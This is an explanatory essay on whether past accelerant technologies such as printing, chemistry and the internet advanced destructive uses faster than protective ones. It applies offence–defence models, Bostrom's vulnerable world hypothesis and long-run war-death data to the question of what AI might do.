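# Did printing, chemistry and the internet favour destructive uses, and would AI be different?

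## The question and its terms

Printing, chemistry and the internet are the usual examples of the few inventions that change how people in nearly every trade learn or discover things. They helped everyone who could use them, including people who wanted to kill. Printers sold manuals of surgery and of gunnery, and chemists made both fertiliser and poison gas. The question is whether such inventions have, on the whole, advanced weapons and other means of mass harm faster than protections against them. Artificial intelligence, which also speeds up research and spreads knowledge, has made this old question current again. People who expect AI to end well and people who expect it to end badly both appeal to the earlier cases.

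### A founder's handbook

In 1540 a Venetian press published Vannoccio Biringuccio's *De la Pirotechnia*, the first printed book to cover the whole of metalworking. Biringuccio had died the year before. *The Pirotechnia of Vannoccio Biringuccio* (1943), a translation by Cyril Stanley Smith and Martha Teach Gnudi, outlines his career in the arms trade. He held a post in the armoury of Siena, then a monopoly on producing saltpetre (the main ingredient of gunpowder) across Sienese territory. He cast an enormous cannon for Florence in 1529 and ended his career as head of the papal foundry and director of papal munitions.

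The sixth of the book's ten parts explains, in neighbouring chapters, how to make moulds for bronze guns, statues and bells. The tenth covers saltpetre, gunpowder, underground mines and exploding metal balls, along with fireworks for festivals. Biringuccio also explains how to refine silver, make glass, burn bricks and cast printing type. According to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011), his account of casting type is the earliest known published blueprint for a skill that printers had kept mostly secret for nearly a century. So a reader could learn from one book both how to arm a fortress and how to equip a print shop.

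Little of this had been written down before. The Linda Hall Library's *Vannoccio Biringuccio* explains that metalworkers kept their art secret and did not record their recipes. Smith adds that none of the roughly thirty thousand works printed in the fifteenth century was on metallurgy. Biringuccio was uneasy about what he was passing on. By Smith's account, he wondered whether people invent out of a wish to serve mankind or from some inner or outer necessity, and he was sarcastic about the clever men who, not content with cannon and shot, kept devising better ways to injure each other.

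In this case, printing gave instructions to both gun founders and bell founders. Counting chapters will not settle whether it favoured destruction, and counting cannon could settle it only once it is clear what "favour" means.

### Accelerants and general-purpose technologies

An accelerant is a technology or body of knowledge that speeds up the creation or spread of knowledge across many fields. Economists have a near equivalent, the "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, sort such inventions by whether they improve observation, analysis, communication or the organisation of research. The microscope and the printing press are both examples of such inventions.

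The better-known term is general-purpose technology, meaning a technology used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, add that it must have no close substitutes, a condition that rules out the felt-tipped pen. Their preferred definition includes a technology with a single function if most of the economy uses it, so the printing press qualifies. They also treat the internet as a general-purpose technology.

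The two categories only partly overlap. Railways meet the economists' definition, but they mostly moved goods and people, and nobody would look to them first to explain faster discovery. Chemistry is harder to classify. A post on an economist's blog, *General purpose technologies* (2012), reports the historian David Edgerton's view that chemistry is a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues would probably split it up. They distinguish technologies, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a particular useful activity, from "general purpose principles", which people use to develop many technologies. In their example, the lever is a technology and mechanical advantage is the principle behind it. On that scheme, the theory of how elements combine is a principle, and knowing how to make nitric acid is a technology. Chemistry counts as an accelerant either way, but it grew over centuries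 and has no launch date, so it is hard to compare the periods before and after it.

The precedents also work in different ways. Printing and the internet spread knowledge. Dittmar reports that the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, which greatly benefited readers, but printing did not itself produce new knowledge. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* describes easier communication as the internet's particular benefit. Chemistry produces knowledge, including knowledge of how to make substances that had never existed.

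AI may do both. Baily and colleagues find that it is used in several stages of research, and suggest that as a writing tool it may come to play a role like that of the printing press. They also describe AI agents, which pursue a broad goal and adjust their plans as they go, such as coding tools that read and change files on their own. None of the older accelerants did that. Someone has to follow the instructions in a manual on casting guns, whereas an agent can carry out some of its own instructions. Baily and colleagues write about productivity and do not discuss who would use such agents or for what.

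### Destructive and protective uses

A destructive use is one meant to kill, injure, persecute or disable, whether the user is a state, a group or one person. A protective use prevents or reduces death and damage, whether from an attack, disease, hunger or an accident. The breadth of this second definition matters a good deal to the answer, because it means comparing cannon with vaccines, fertiliser and clean water as well as fortress walls, rather than only with protections against weapons.

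The terms apply to uses, since the same object can be used in either way. A cannon on a town wall kills besiegers and may also save the town from a massacre, so it counts under both terms. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly treat most AI systems as neutral in themselves. They class an application as offensive if it puts society more at risk and as defensive if it makes society safer.

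### Four meanings of "favoured"

A claim that an accelerant favoured destruction can mean at least four things, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean.

The claim that a technology favoured destructive uses can mean that weapons arrived sooner than protections. The relevant measure is then the protection lag, the time between a means of harm becoming usable and a protection against it being in wide use. Even if protection eventually becomes nearly complete, a long lag leaves people exposed in the meantime.

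It can be a claim about cost, namely that attack became cheaper relative to defence. Scholars of international relations call this relation the offence–defence balance. The blog The Course Correct defines it as the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what it costs the defender to stop it:

offence–defence balance = cost of attack ÷ cost of defence

If invading a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending it, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage. If the attacker can succeed by spending half as much as the defender must, the ratio is 0.5 and the attacker has the advantage.

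Some people mean that smaller groups became able to kill more people. That could be true even if armies gained nothing against each other.

Others mean that total harm rose more than total protection. Testing that claim means comparing realised harm, the deaths and damage that happened, with the deaths and damage that protections averted. Near misses and the damage existing weapons could do if someone used them all are separate matters.

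An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose an accelerant spreads over several decades, and costs and yearly deaths change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attack | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of defence | 200 | 40 |
| Cost of attack ÷ cost of defence | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Yearly deaths from violence | 50 | 30 |
| Yearly deaths from disease | 1,000 | 400 |

The accelerant favoured destruction on cost. The attacker's costs fell by 90% and the defender's by 80%, so a defender who once had to spend 2 for every 1 the attacker spent now has to spend 4.

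Judged by totals, the technology did not favour destructive uses, since violence kills 20 fewer people a year and disease kills 600 fewer. Attacks can become cheaper and still become rarer, perhaps because fewer people want to make them or because fear of retaliation deters them. Defenders may also pay for protection, which is now affordable for a town with 50 to spend and was not before.

We can infer less about small groups from the same costs. A group with 20 to spend can now mount the attack but could not before. The table does not include the number of deaths in each attack, so we cannot tell from it whether the group could kill more people than before. It also has no dates, so it gives no information about timing.

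In the table, the share of these deaths caused by violence rose from just under 5% at the start to 7% at the end. The share rose because deaths from disease fell faster than deaths from violence, not because the world became more violent.

### The counterfactual problem

Even if everyone agreed on one of these meanings and had good figures for it, the figures would not show that the accelerant was responsible. To know what an accelerant did, we need some idea of what would have happened without it. In the invented example, sewers might account for the whole fall in disease. Likewise, weapons that improved after an accelerant arrived might have improved without it.

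The *Pirotechnia* is a good example. European guns improved in the age of print, but the historian Fernand Braudel, whom Dittmar cites, counted artillery, printing and ocean navigation as three great technological revolutions of the years 1400 to 1800, so gunnery and printing were advancing together. Rulers were paying Biringuccio to cast cannon well before he published anything about it. He did not claim to have invented the methods in his book, and Smith judged that the broad principles had built up slowly over earlier generations. The book may not even have been enough to teach the methods, because much of a founder's ability is tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and which written instructions do not convey. Dittmar notes that industrial techniques spread largely because skilled workers moved from place to place.

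The printed version still had some effect. Peter Whitehorn's English military handbook of 1560 took its chapters on gunpowder and mines almost entirely from Biringuccio, including the pictures, so the text reached readers in a place its author never went. It is much harder to say how many guns that added.

Dittmar's own study uses a better method, though on a different outcome. Economists had looked for the printing press's effect on productivity and income per head and found none. Dittmar compared cities instead. Those where printers set up presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. That alone is weak evidence that presses caused the growth, because printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow quickly anyway.

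So Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to help predict how early it got a press. Around 1450 only a few men in Mainz knew how the technology worked, and it spread outwards from there in rough circles. Distance from Mainz does not predict how fast a city grew before printing arrived, and it shows no link with other known causes of growth. Differences in adoption that come from distance alone are therefore close to random, and if the cities that got presses earlier for this reason then grew faster, printing is the likely cause. Dittmar found a large effect by this method as well. The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected a city's growth after 1500 only through printing, which the earlier growth figures support but do not prove.

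A similar test for weapons would need some places that got the accelerant early for reasons unrelated to their wars. Even then, comparing cities would miss much of the effect, since a gun cast in one city can kill people in another. Chemistry had no single starting point, as printing had in Mainz, and the internet reached most of the world within a few decades, which left few places for comparison. Historians mostly have to rely on weaker evidence, such as tracing a particular path from a text to a copy to a workshop, or checking whether fields that took up an accelerant early pulled ahead of those that took it up late. The same problem applies to protections. Medicine improved after printing and after chemistry, as guns did, but in neither case does the timing prove that the accelerant was the cause.

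### Three answers

Scholars and commentators give three main answers. The first is that new knowledge helps attackers more. Corsi and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop and deploy than defensive ones. The second is that protection has kept pace. Maxwell Tabarrok takes a view close to this in his essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, and a reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, partly agrees with him. The third is that funding and institutions determine whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The Course Correct comes close to this view when it argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on innovation, though it disputes that there is any single offence–defence balance to shift.

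## The view that new knowledge helps attackers more

The best-known version of the pessimistic answer is Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), a *Wired* essay. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had worked on the software of the early internet, and he believed the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to need large-scale work, so mass killing was in practice limited to governments. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to remove those obstacles. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike bombs, some of the products could also copy themselves.

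The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks people have avoided the black ball so far through luck rather than care.

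Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some metal, some glass and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the idea. If he had kept quiet, they would have found it themselves. Governments might have closed physics departments and, once bombs had destroyed a few cities, confiscated glass and batteries. In the optimistic version, people flee the cities and live under constant surveillance without electricity.

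Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary enough that a few people want mass destruction. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

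Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reason in a similar way about AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI much as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology. States would deter each other from rushing for dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, and would keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They would also strengthen their own economies and armed forces, partly by making chips and drones at home. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would spread a technology widely if it mainly helped defenders, and restrict it if it helped attackers cause catastrophes. They expect AI to help attackers more in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids.

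None of these writers relies much on printing or chemistry. Bostrom calls the overall effect of past inventions overwhelmingly positive, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that comparing AI with the printing press understates the danger to national security. (The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who holds that printing helped to spread Europe's witch-hunts, is readier to argue from the record.) A reassuring history would therefore not refute them by itself. Their premises are general, though, and apply to old accelerants as well as new ones:

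1. An accelerant makes every capability cheaper, including the capability to kill.
2. An attacker needs one weak point, while a defender has to cover all of them.
3. A protection has to reach nearly everyone, while an attack does not.
4. Threats of punishment do not stop every attacker.

### Cheaper capabilities

An accelerant does much more to make instructions available than to make materials available. Physicists around the world came to understand the chain reaction, yet by 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knew of no group outside a government believed to have had one. So an accelerant helps most with weapons for which ignorance is the main obstacle. Joy's argument depends on such weapons becoming common, and he was wrong about the timing of one of them. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything from individual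 atoms, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples.

Even where new knowledge makes capabilities easier to acquire, the ability to defend is one of them. Attackers gain only if attack becomes easier by more than defence does, so people who hold this view need to give a reason to expect that.

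### One weak point

The usual argument for this view comes from computer security. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours, on average, to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has 1,000 hours a year for testing, while Brian, whose job is to keep him out, has ten million.

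In Anderson's example, a piece of software has a million bugs, and testers find one for every thousand hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, tests for a thousand hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, does 10,000 times as much testing. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs a year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but his assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so he overstates the defender's success. At the end of the year, Brian has almost certainly not found Paddy's bug.

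Anderson described three things that could limit the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers. A single fix might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) could do for some common errors. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. He did not expect this last remedy soon, because software companies win markets by making developers' work easy, and tight security makes it harder.

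Many security engineers dislike the slogan that attackers need only one flaw while defenders need to be perfect. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that an attack seldom ends when the attacker gets in. If engineers confine each program so that it can reach little else, an intruder has to combine several flaws. If somebody is monitoring the network, one mistake can expose the intruder, so the attacker now has to be perfect. Gaynor thinks the defenders have won when a break-in costs more than the loot is worth. That standard is sensible for thieves, but not for attackers who will spend whatever it takes to do damage.

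An example with invented numbers shows how strong the reply is. Suppose a network has 100 entry points, and each has a 1% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is 63%. If the intruder must then pass three more barriers, with one try and a 30% chance of success at each, the chance of complete success drops to just under 2%.

But an accelerant can improve the intruder's skill at every step. If the chance of passing each barrier doubles to 60%, the chance of complete success rises eightfold, to about 14%. A long chain of steps protects well against clumsy attackers but much less well once they improve, unless the barriers improve too. The same goes for someone who has to obtain a germ, grow it, keep it alive and release it.

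### Getting protection to everyone

People remain exposed until a protection reaches them. Hendrycks and colleagues point to "patch lag", the delay between someone finding a flaw in software and the operator fixing it. In power grids and water systems this can last for years or decades. Some systems cannot stop running for an update, some need old software to work with other equipment, and sometimes the software's developer has gone out of business. In biology, they expect work on a cure to lag behind the creation and release of a new germ, which multiplies in the meantime. Corsi and colleagues add that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defence.

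Delays of this kind matter more when everything else speeds up. Suppose attackers need 300 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack and operators need 100 days to install the fix. The operators finish 200 days before the attack is ready. If new tools cut the attackers' time to 30 days and installation still takes 100, the operators are exposed for 70 days. A reader made the general point in a comment on Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), although he was not sure he believed it.

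How much this helps attackers varies a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. An attacker who wants to conquer a country, rather than just damage it, also has to spread out and hold ground.

### Attackers whom threats do not stop

Deterrence is the usual reason why cheap attacks stay rare, but it is unlikely to stop people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He offers no data for that figure, but notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

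The danger depends on how many of these people could carry out an attack and how much damage each attack would do. If one in a thousand of the 8,000 had the skill, there would be 8 dangerous people. If an accelerant raised that to one in ten, there would be 800, even if no one became more hostile. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years.

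This also limits how much persuasion or mental health care could reduce the risk. Bostrom guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would try to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so a catastrophe could require hundreds of attackers or just one.

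States have more to lose, but technology can undermine deterrence between them too. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect during the Cold War, whichever superpower fired first might have escaped retaliation. Either could then have started a war for fear that the other would strike first, even with no fanatics involved. Bostrom calls this case "safe first strike".

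Hanson complains more generally, in Overcoming Bias, that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. That is a fair warning, but it does not show that the scenarios are impossible. How much harm lone attackers and small groups have done is a separate, empirical question.

### When both sides grow

The one-weak-point argument compares an attacker with a defender at a fixed level of resources, but an accelerant strengthens both. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out what happens when both sides grow together.

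Take a program with 100 undiscovered flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a share x of them, searching independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds before anyone can use it. The attacker finds 100x flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − x of those, so

usable flaws = 100x(1 − x)

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds a tenth of them, the attacker has 10, the defender has fixed one of those, and 9 are usable. If each finds half, 25 are usable. If each finds nine-tenths, only 9 are usable again. As both sides find more flaws, the attacker gains until each is finding half of them, and after that the defender gains. Early on, the two searches hardly overlap, so most of what the attacker finds is new to the defender. Later, the defender has already found most of the flaws.

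A defender with far more time faces the same curve. In Anderson's example, Brian, the defender, has 10,000 times as many hours to look for bugs as Paddy, the attacker. If discoveries rise in proportion to hours, giving both men ten times as many hours raises the number of bugs Paddy can use from about 1 to 9. With fifty times as many, the number is 25. It falls to zero only when they have a hundred times as many, because Brian then finds every bug.

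The attacker may also need only one of the nine usable flaws. In the 100-flaw example, the expected number of usable flaws doesn't fall below one until each side has found 99. Some attacks need more, such as the Stuxnet worm, which exploited four flaws to get at an Iranian nuclear plant. An attack that needs four becomes difficult a little sooner, because the expected number falls below four once each side has found 96.

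Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar rise and fall in a model of land war. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point. If each side has one unit, the attacker masses its whole force at one point while the defender spreads its force across all ten, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at each point and nothing gets through.

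Garfinkel and Dafoe's real-world example is the Maginot Line, which fortified France's eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany's successful 1940 plan exploited this gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

### When growth does not end up helping the defender

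The 100-flaw example assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If both find the same 50, the attacker can use none of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might increase this overlap. But they also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers have rarely found the flaws that defenders find, so defenders achieve little by searching. They report that the most sophisticated study supports him but does not settle the question.

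It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers write twice as much code while both sides double their searching, there are 200 flaws, each side still finds half, and the attacker can use 50 instead of 25. A technology that speeds up writing software as much as checking it might therefore never reduce the number of flaws the attacker can use.

Another assumption is that each hour of searching turns up as many flaws as the last. The remaining flaws are probably the hardest to find, so finding nine-tenths of all flaws rather than half could take far more than 1.8 times the effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested diminishing returns and found the same basic pattern, but it may take much longer before further searching starts to favour the defender.

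The most doubtful assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find before attackers can use it. If they fix only half of those flaws in time, the number of usable flaws becomes 100x(1 − x/2), and the curve never turns down.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
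| 1.0 | 0 | 50 |

Patch lag is one reason to expect something like the right-hand column. Another is that some people who find flaws would rather keep them secret. Anderson describes an American intelligence agency that has discovered a flaw in Windows. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese.

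Some forms of attack may favour the attacker at every scale. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, growth ends up helping the defender if four conditions hold: full coverage of a point stops nearly any attack there, a rich enough defender can fully cover every point, a poorer one leaves gaps worth exploiting, and an attack succeeds overall only if it succeeds at some point. Missile defence probably can't provide coverage that stops nearly every attack, because interceptors miss and large numbers of them would get in each other's way. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, an average of 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. The Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, was a larger failure of this kind, cited by both Joy and Hendrycks and colleagues.

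Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with germs to later work. Coverage looks like the difficult condition in defending against those attacks too. Chris Said, another reader of Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that hundreds of new viruses might require hundreds of vaccines. Sterilising the air with ultraviolet light could work against many viruses at once, though he worried about its side effects.

The scaling result also applies only to the growth of existing forms of conflict. New knowledge can create new forms, against which defenders may start with almost no coverage. If a field keeps producing new kinds of attack, its defenders could spend most of their time on the rising part of the curve, even if each kind would eventually favour the defender.

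An advantage for attackers does not translate directly into harm either, at least between states. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then takes little spending on arms. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending on arms. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller and quicker, with fewer losses. So a further shift towards attack could leave the two states better or worse off, depending on where they started. In the model, both states weigh what they would lose in a war, which Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not do.

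## The view that protection has kept pace

Writers who think protection has kept pace argue from what people have done with new technology, whereas Joy and Bostrom argue mostly from what it would let somebody do. Weapons have improved enormously since Biringuccio cast cannon for Florence. If new knowledge had helped attackers much more than everyone else, violence ought to be killing a far larger share of humanity now than then.

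### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok's main evidence is a chart of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share varies widely from year to year, but he finds almost no long-run trend. Soldiers fought with swords and horses in 1640 and with tanks and aircraft in 1940, yet war killed about the same share of humanity in both years. Both years fell during exceptionally bad wars, so this compares one peak with another. Tabarrok adds that no invention since 1650 has pushed the death rate far outside its previous range. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to do so.

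Tabarrok makes the same argument about computing and biology. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, so a lone criminal can now carry more of it in a pocket than IBM had ever produced by then. Viruses and ransomware persist, but they do not threaten a large part of the online economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, and he sees no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

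These two cases are weaker than the one about war. Governments keep most of their hacking secret, and one of Tabarrok's readers, christian.r, doubted that outsiders could judge the balance between attackers and defenders. Businesses also avoid putting things online that they cannot protect, which keeps losses down whichever side has the advantage. Cheaper genome sequencing helps an attacker with only part of the work of making and spreading a germ, and it helps doctors and vaccine designers at least as much.

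The war figures also have problems. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) explains how its researchers built such a series from the political scientist Peter Brecke's catalogue. Brecke looked for every political conflict since 1400 that killed at least 32 people in a year, and tried to include civilians and people who died of hunger or disease because of the fighting. Where he found no death toll, Our World in Data enters 32. Brecke called the catalogue unfinished and could easily imagine it growing by 20% or more. The gaps are largest in the early centuries and outside Europe, so the early death rates were probably higher than the chart shows. A complete record might slope downwards, which would support Tabarrok, but the early tolls that do exist are often little better than guesses.

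### The years since 2013

War has become deadlier since the last year on the chart. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). There were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, more than in any year since 1946, and eight of them were between states. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Conflict trends* attributes the toll mainly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the bombardment of Gaza and the violence in Sudan. Deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500 in a year, largely because of Sudan.

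Since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, only 2022 has been worse. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg puts the 2022 death toll at about 317,000. Recent counts also tend to be revised. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) first put the 2024 toll at nearly 160,000, about 27,000 below the later figure.

In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths come to 3 per 100,000. This rate isn't directly comparable with those in Tabarrok's chart, because Uppsala leaves out the deaths from hunger and disease that Brecke tried to include. Battle deaths allow a fairer comparison. HumanProgress' *Battle death rate is declining* gives a peak of 23 per 100,000 in 1953 and a fall of about 95% by 2016, to just over 1. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, counts about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving states in 2025, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000. The rate has therefore risen by more than half since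 2016 but is still less than a tenth of its 1953 peak.

The Uppsala researchers link the rise partly to the United States turning away from the international order it built after 1945, though one of them told NPR that their data could not show that particular American policies directly caused it. On these figures, the death rate has so far stayed within its previous range.

### Deadlier weapons and scattered armies

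In *Social Development*, the Stanford historian Ian Morris (2010) tried to measure how much deadlier weapons became while the death rate stayed within that range. He scored the destructive power of armed forces in the most developed part of the West, based on the number of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, and their speed, defences and logistics. He set the score for 2000 at 250 points and worked backwards.

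| Year | Western war-making score | Growth over the century before |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.13 | |
| 1600 | 0.18 | 1.4-fold |
| 1700 | 0.35 | 1.9-fold |
| 1800 | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 1900 | 5 | 10-fold |
| 2000 | 250 | 50-fold |

The score rises about 1,900-fold in five centuries. If a yearly war death rate of 10 per 100,000 people had risen by the same factor, war would now kill nearly a fifth of humanity every year.

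The scores are very subjective. Morris calls the fifty-fold rise a "guesstimate" and treats anything from 25-fold to 100-fold as reasonable, though elsewhere in the same work he calls it twentyfold. He admits that his figure for 1800 could be far off. Even armies of the same date are hard to compare. Morris rates the West as 20 times as strong as the East in 2000, while the wargame designer James Dunnigan's scores, which Morris also reports, put the United States only three to five times ahead of China.

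Still, the direction of change is clear. A British rifleman of 1900 fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, and an M16 can fire at least 700. Even if Morris's figure for the twentieth century is double the true value, the rise since 1500 is nearly a thousandfold. But because the index adds attack and defence together, it can't show whether attack grew faster than defence.

Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer who became a military historian, explained much of the gap between the deadliness of weapons and the number of deaths in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). As weapons grew deadlier, armies spread out. By Dupuy's estimates, 100,000 soldiers in an ancient army occupied about one square kilometre. In the Napoleonic Wars they occupied about 20, in the First World War about 250 and in the Second about 2,750.

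Imagine a shell that kills everyone within an area of 1,000 square metres. At the ancient density it would kill 100 soldiers. In a Napoleonic army it would kill 5. At the density of the Second World War there would be only one soldier in every 27 such areas, so most shells landing at random would hit nobody. Soldiers also dug trenches and hid. Dupuy found that, on the whole, the share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle fell as weapons improved. (Battles that had once lasted a day came to last for months, so smaller daily losses did not always mean smaller totals.)

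This is good evidence that people protect themselves in ways nobody would predict from the weapon alone. But a city cannot scatter as an army can, and its people are most at risk from the weapons that account for much of Morris's last fifty-fold rise.

### Longer lives and better surgery

Protective uses, in the broad sense that includes medicine, can save victims after an attack. In *Murder and Medicine* (2002), Anthony Harris and colleagues looked for this effect in American police figures from 1960 to 1999. The share of serious criminal assaults that ended in death fell from 5.6% to 1.7% over that period, although guns had not become any less deadly. Harris and colleagues attributed most of the fall to faster ambulances, trauma centres and better surgery. They estimated that with the medicine of 1960 the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year in the late 1990s,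 rather than the actual 15,000 to 20,000.

That estimate may be too high. It depends on how many assaults the police recorded, and they probably became more willing to record minor ones over those decades. If the police record 200 assaults where they would once have recorded 100, the share that end in death halves even if medical care hasn't improved. But even a much smaller effect would matter for interpreting Tabarrok's chart. One of his readers suggested that deadlier weapons and better medicine may have cancelled out, in which case the flat death rate is the net result of two large, opposing changes.

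Medicine did far more outside war. Average world life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now, despite two world wars. The 244,600 deaths that Uppsala counted in 2025 were about 0.4% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. These figures are strong evidence that total protection has kept pace with total harm. They don't show which accelerant was responsible or whether attack became cheaper.

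The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the bolder claim in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence itself has declined over the long run. Homicide rates in western Europe, for example, fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Pinker credits stronger states, trade and changes in how people think, and believes the power of weapons had little effect either way. He suggests that growing literacy helped turn Europeans against torture and slavery.

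If Pinker is right, violence declined mostly because fewer people wanted to kill, and less because protection improved. That would be good news, but it would not help much against Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", whose members still want to kill.

### Does every attacker have to defend something?

Tabarrok suggests, in what he calls an underdeveloped explanation, that the line is flat because anyone who attacks must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to keep other people out of their own machines. Suppose a new kind of tank lets any army break through any border. The first country to use it can seize a neighbour's province, but a third country can take the province from it in the same way. Since everyone has become better at attacking and worse at defending, the balance of power may hardly change.

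Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the essay, pointed out that this doesn't fit the case Tabarrok opens with, a "crazy person" who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon. Such a person has no territory to hold. Another commenter, David Manheim, concluded that if the need for self-defence explains past stability, people should worry more about biological weapons, because the explanation fails there. This seems right, and it is the most damaging reply to Tabarrok's theory, though it doesn't challenge his data.

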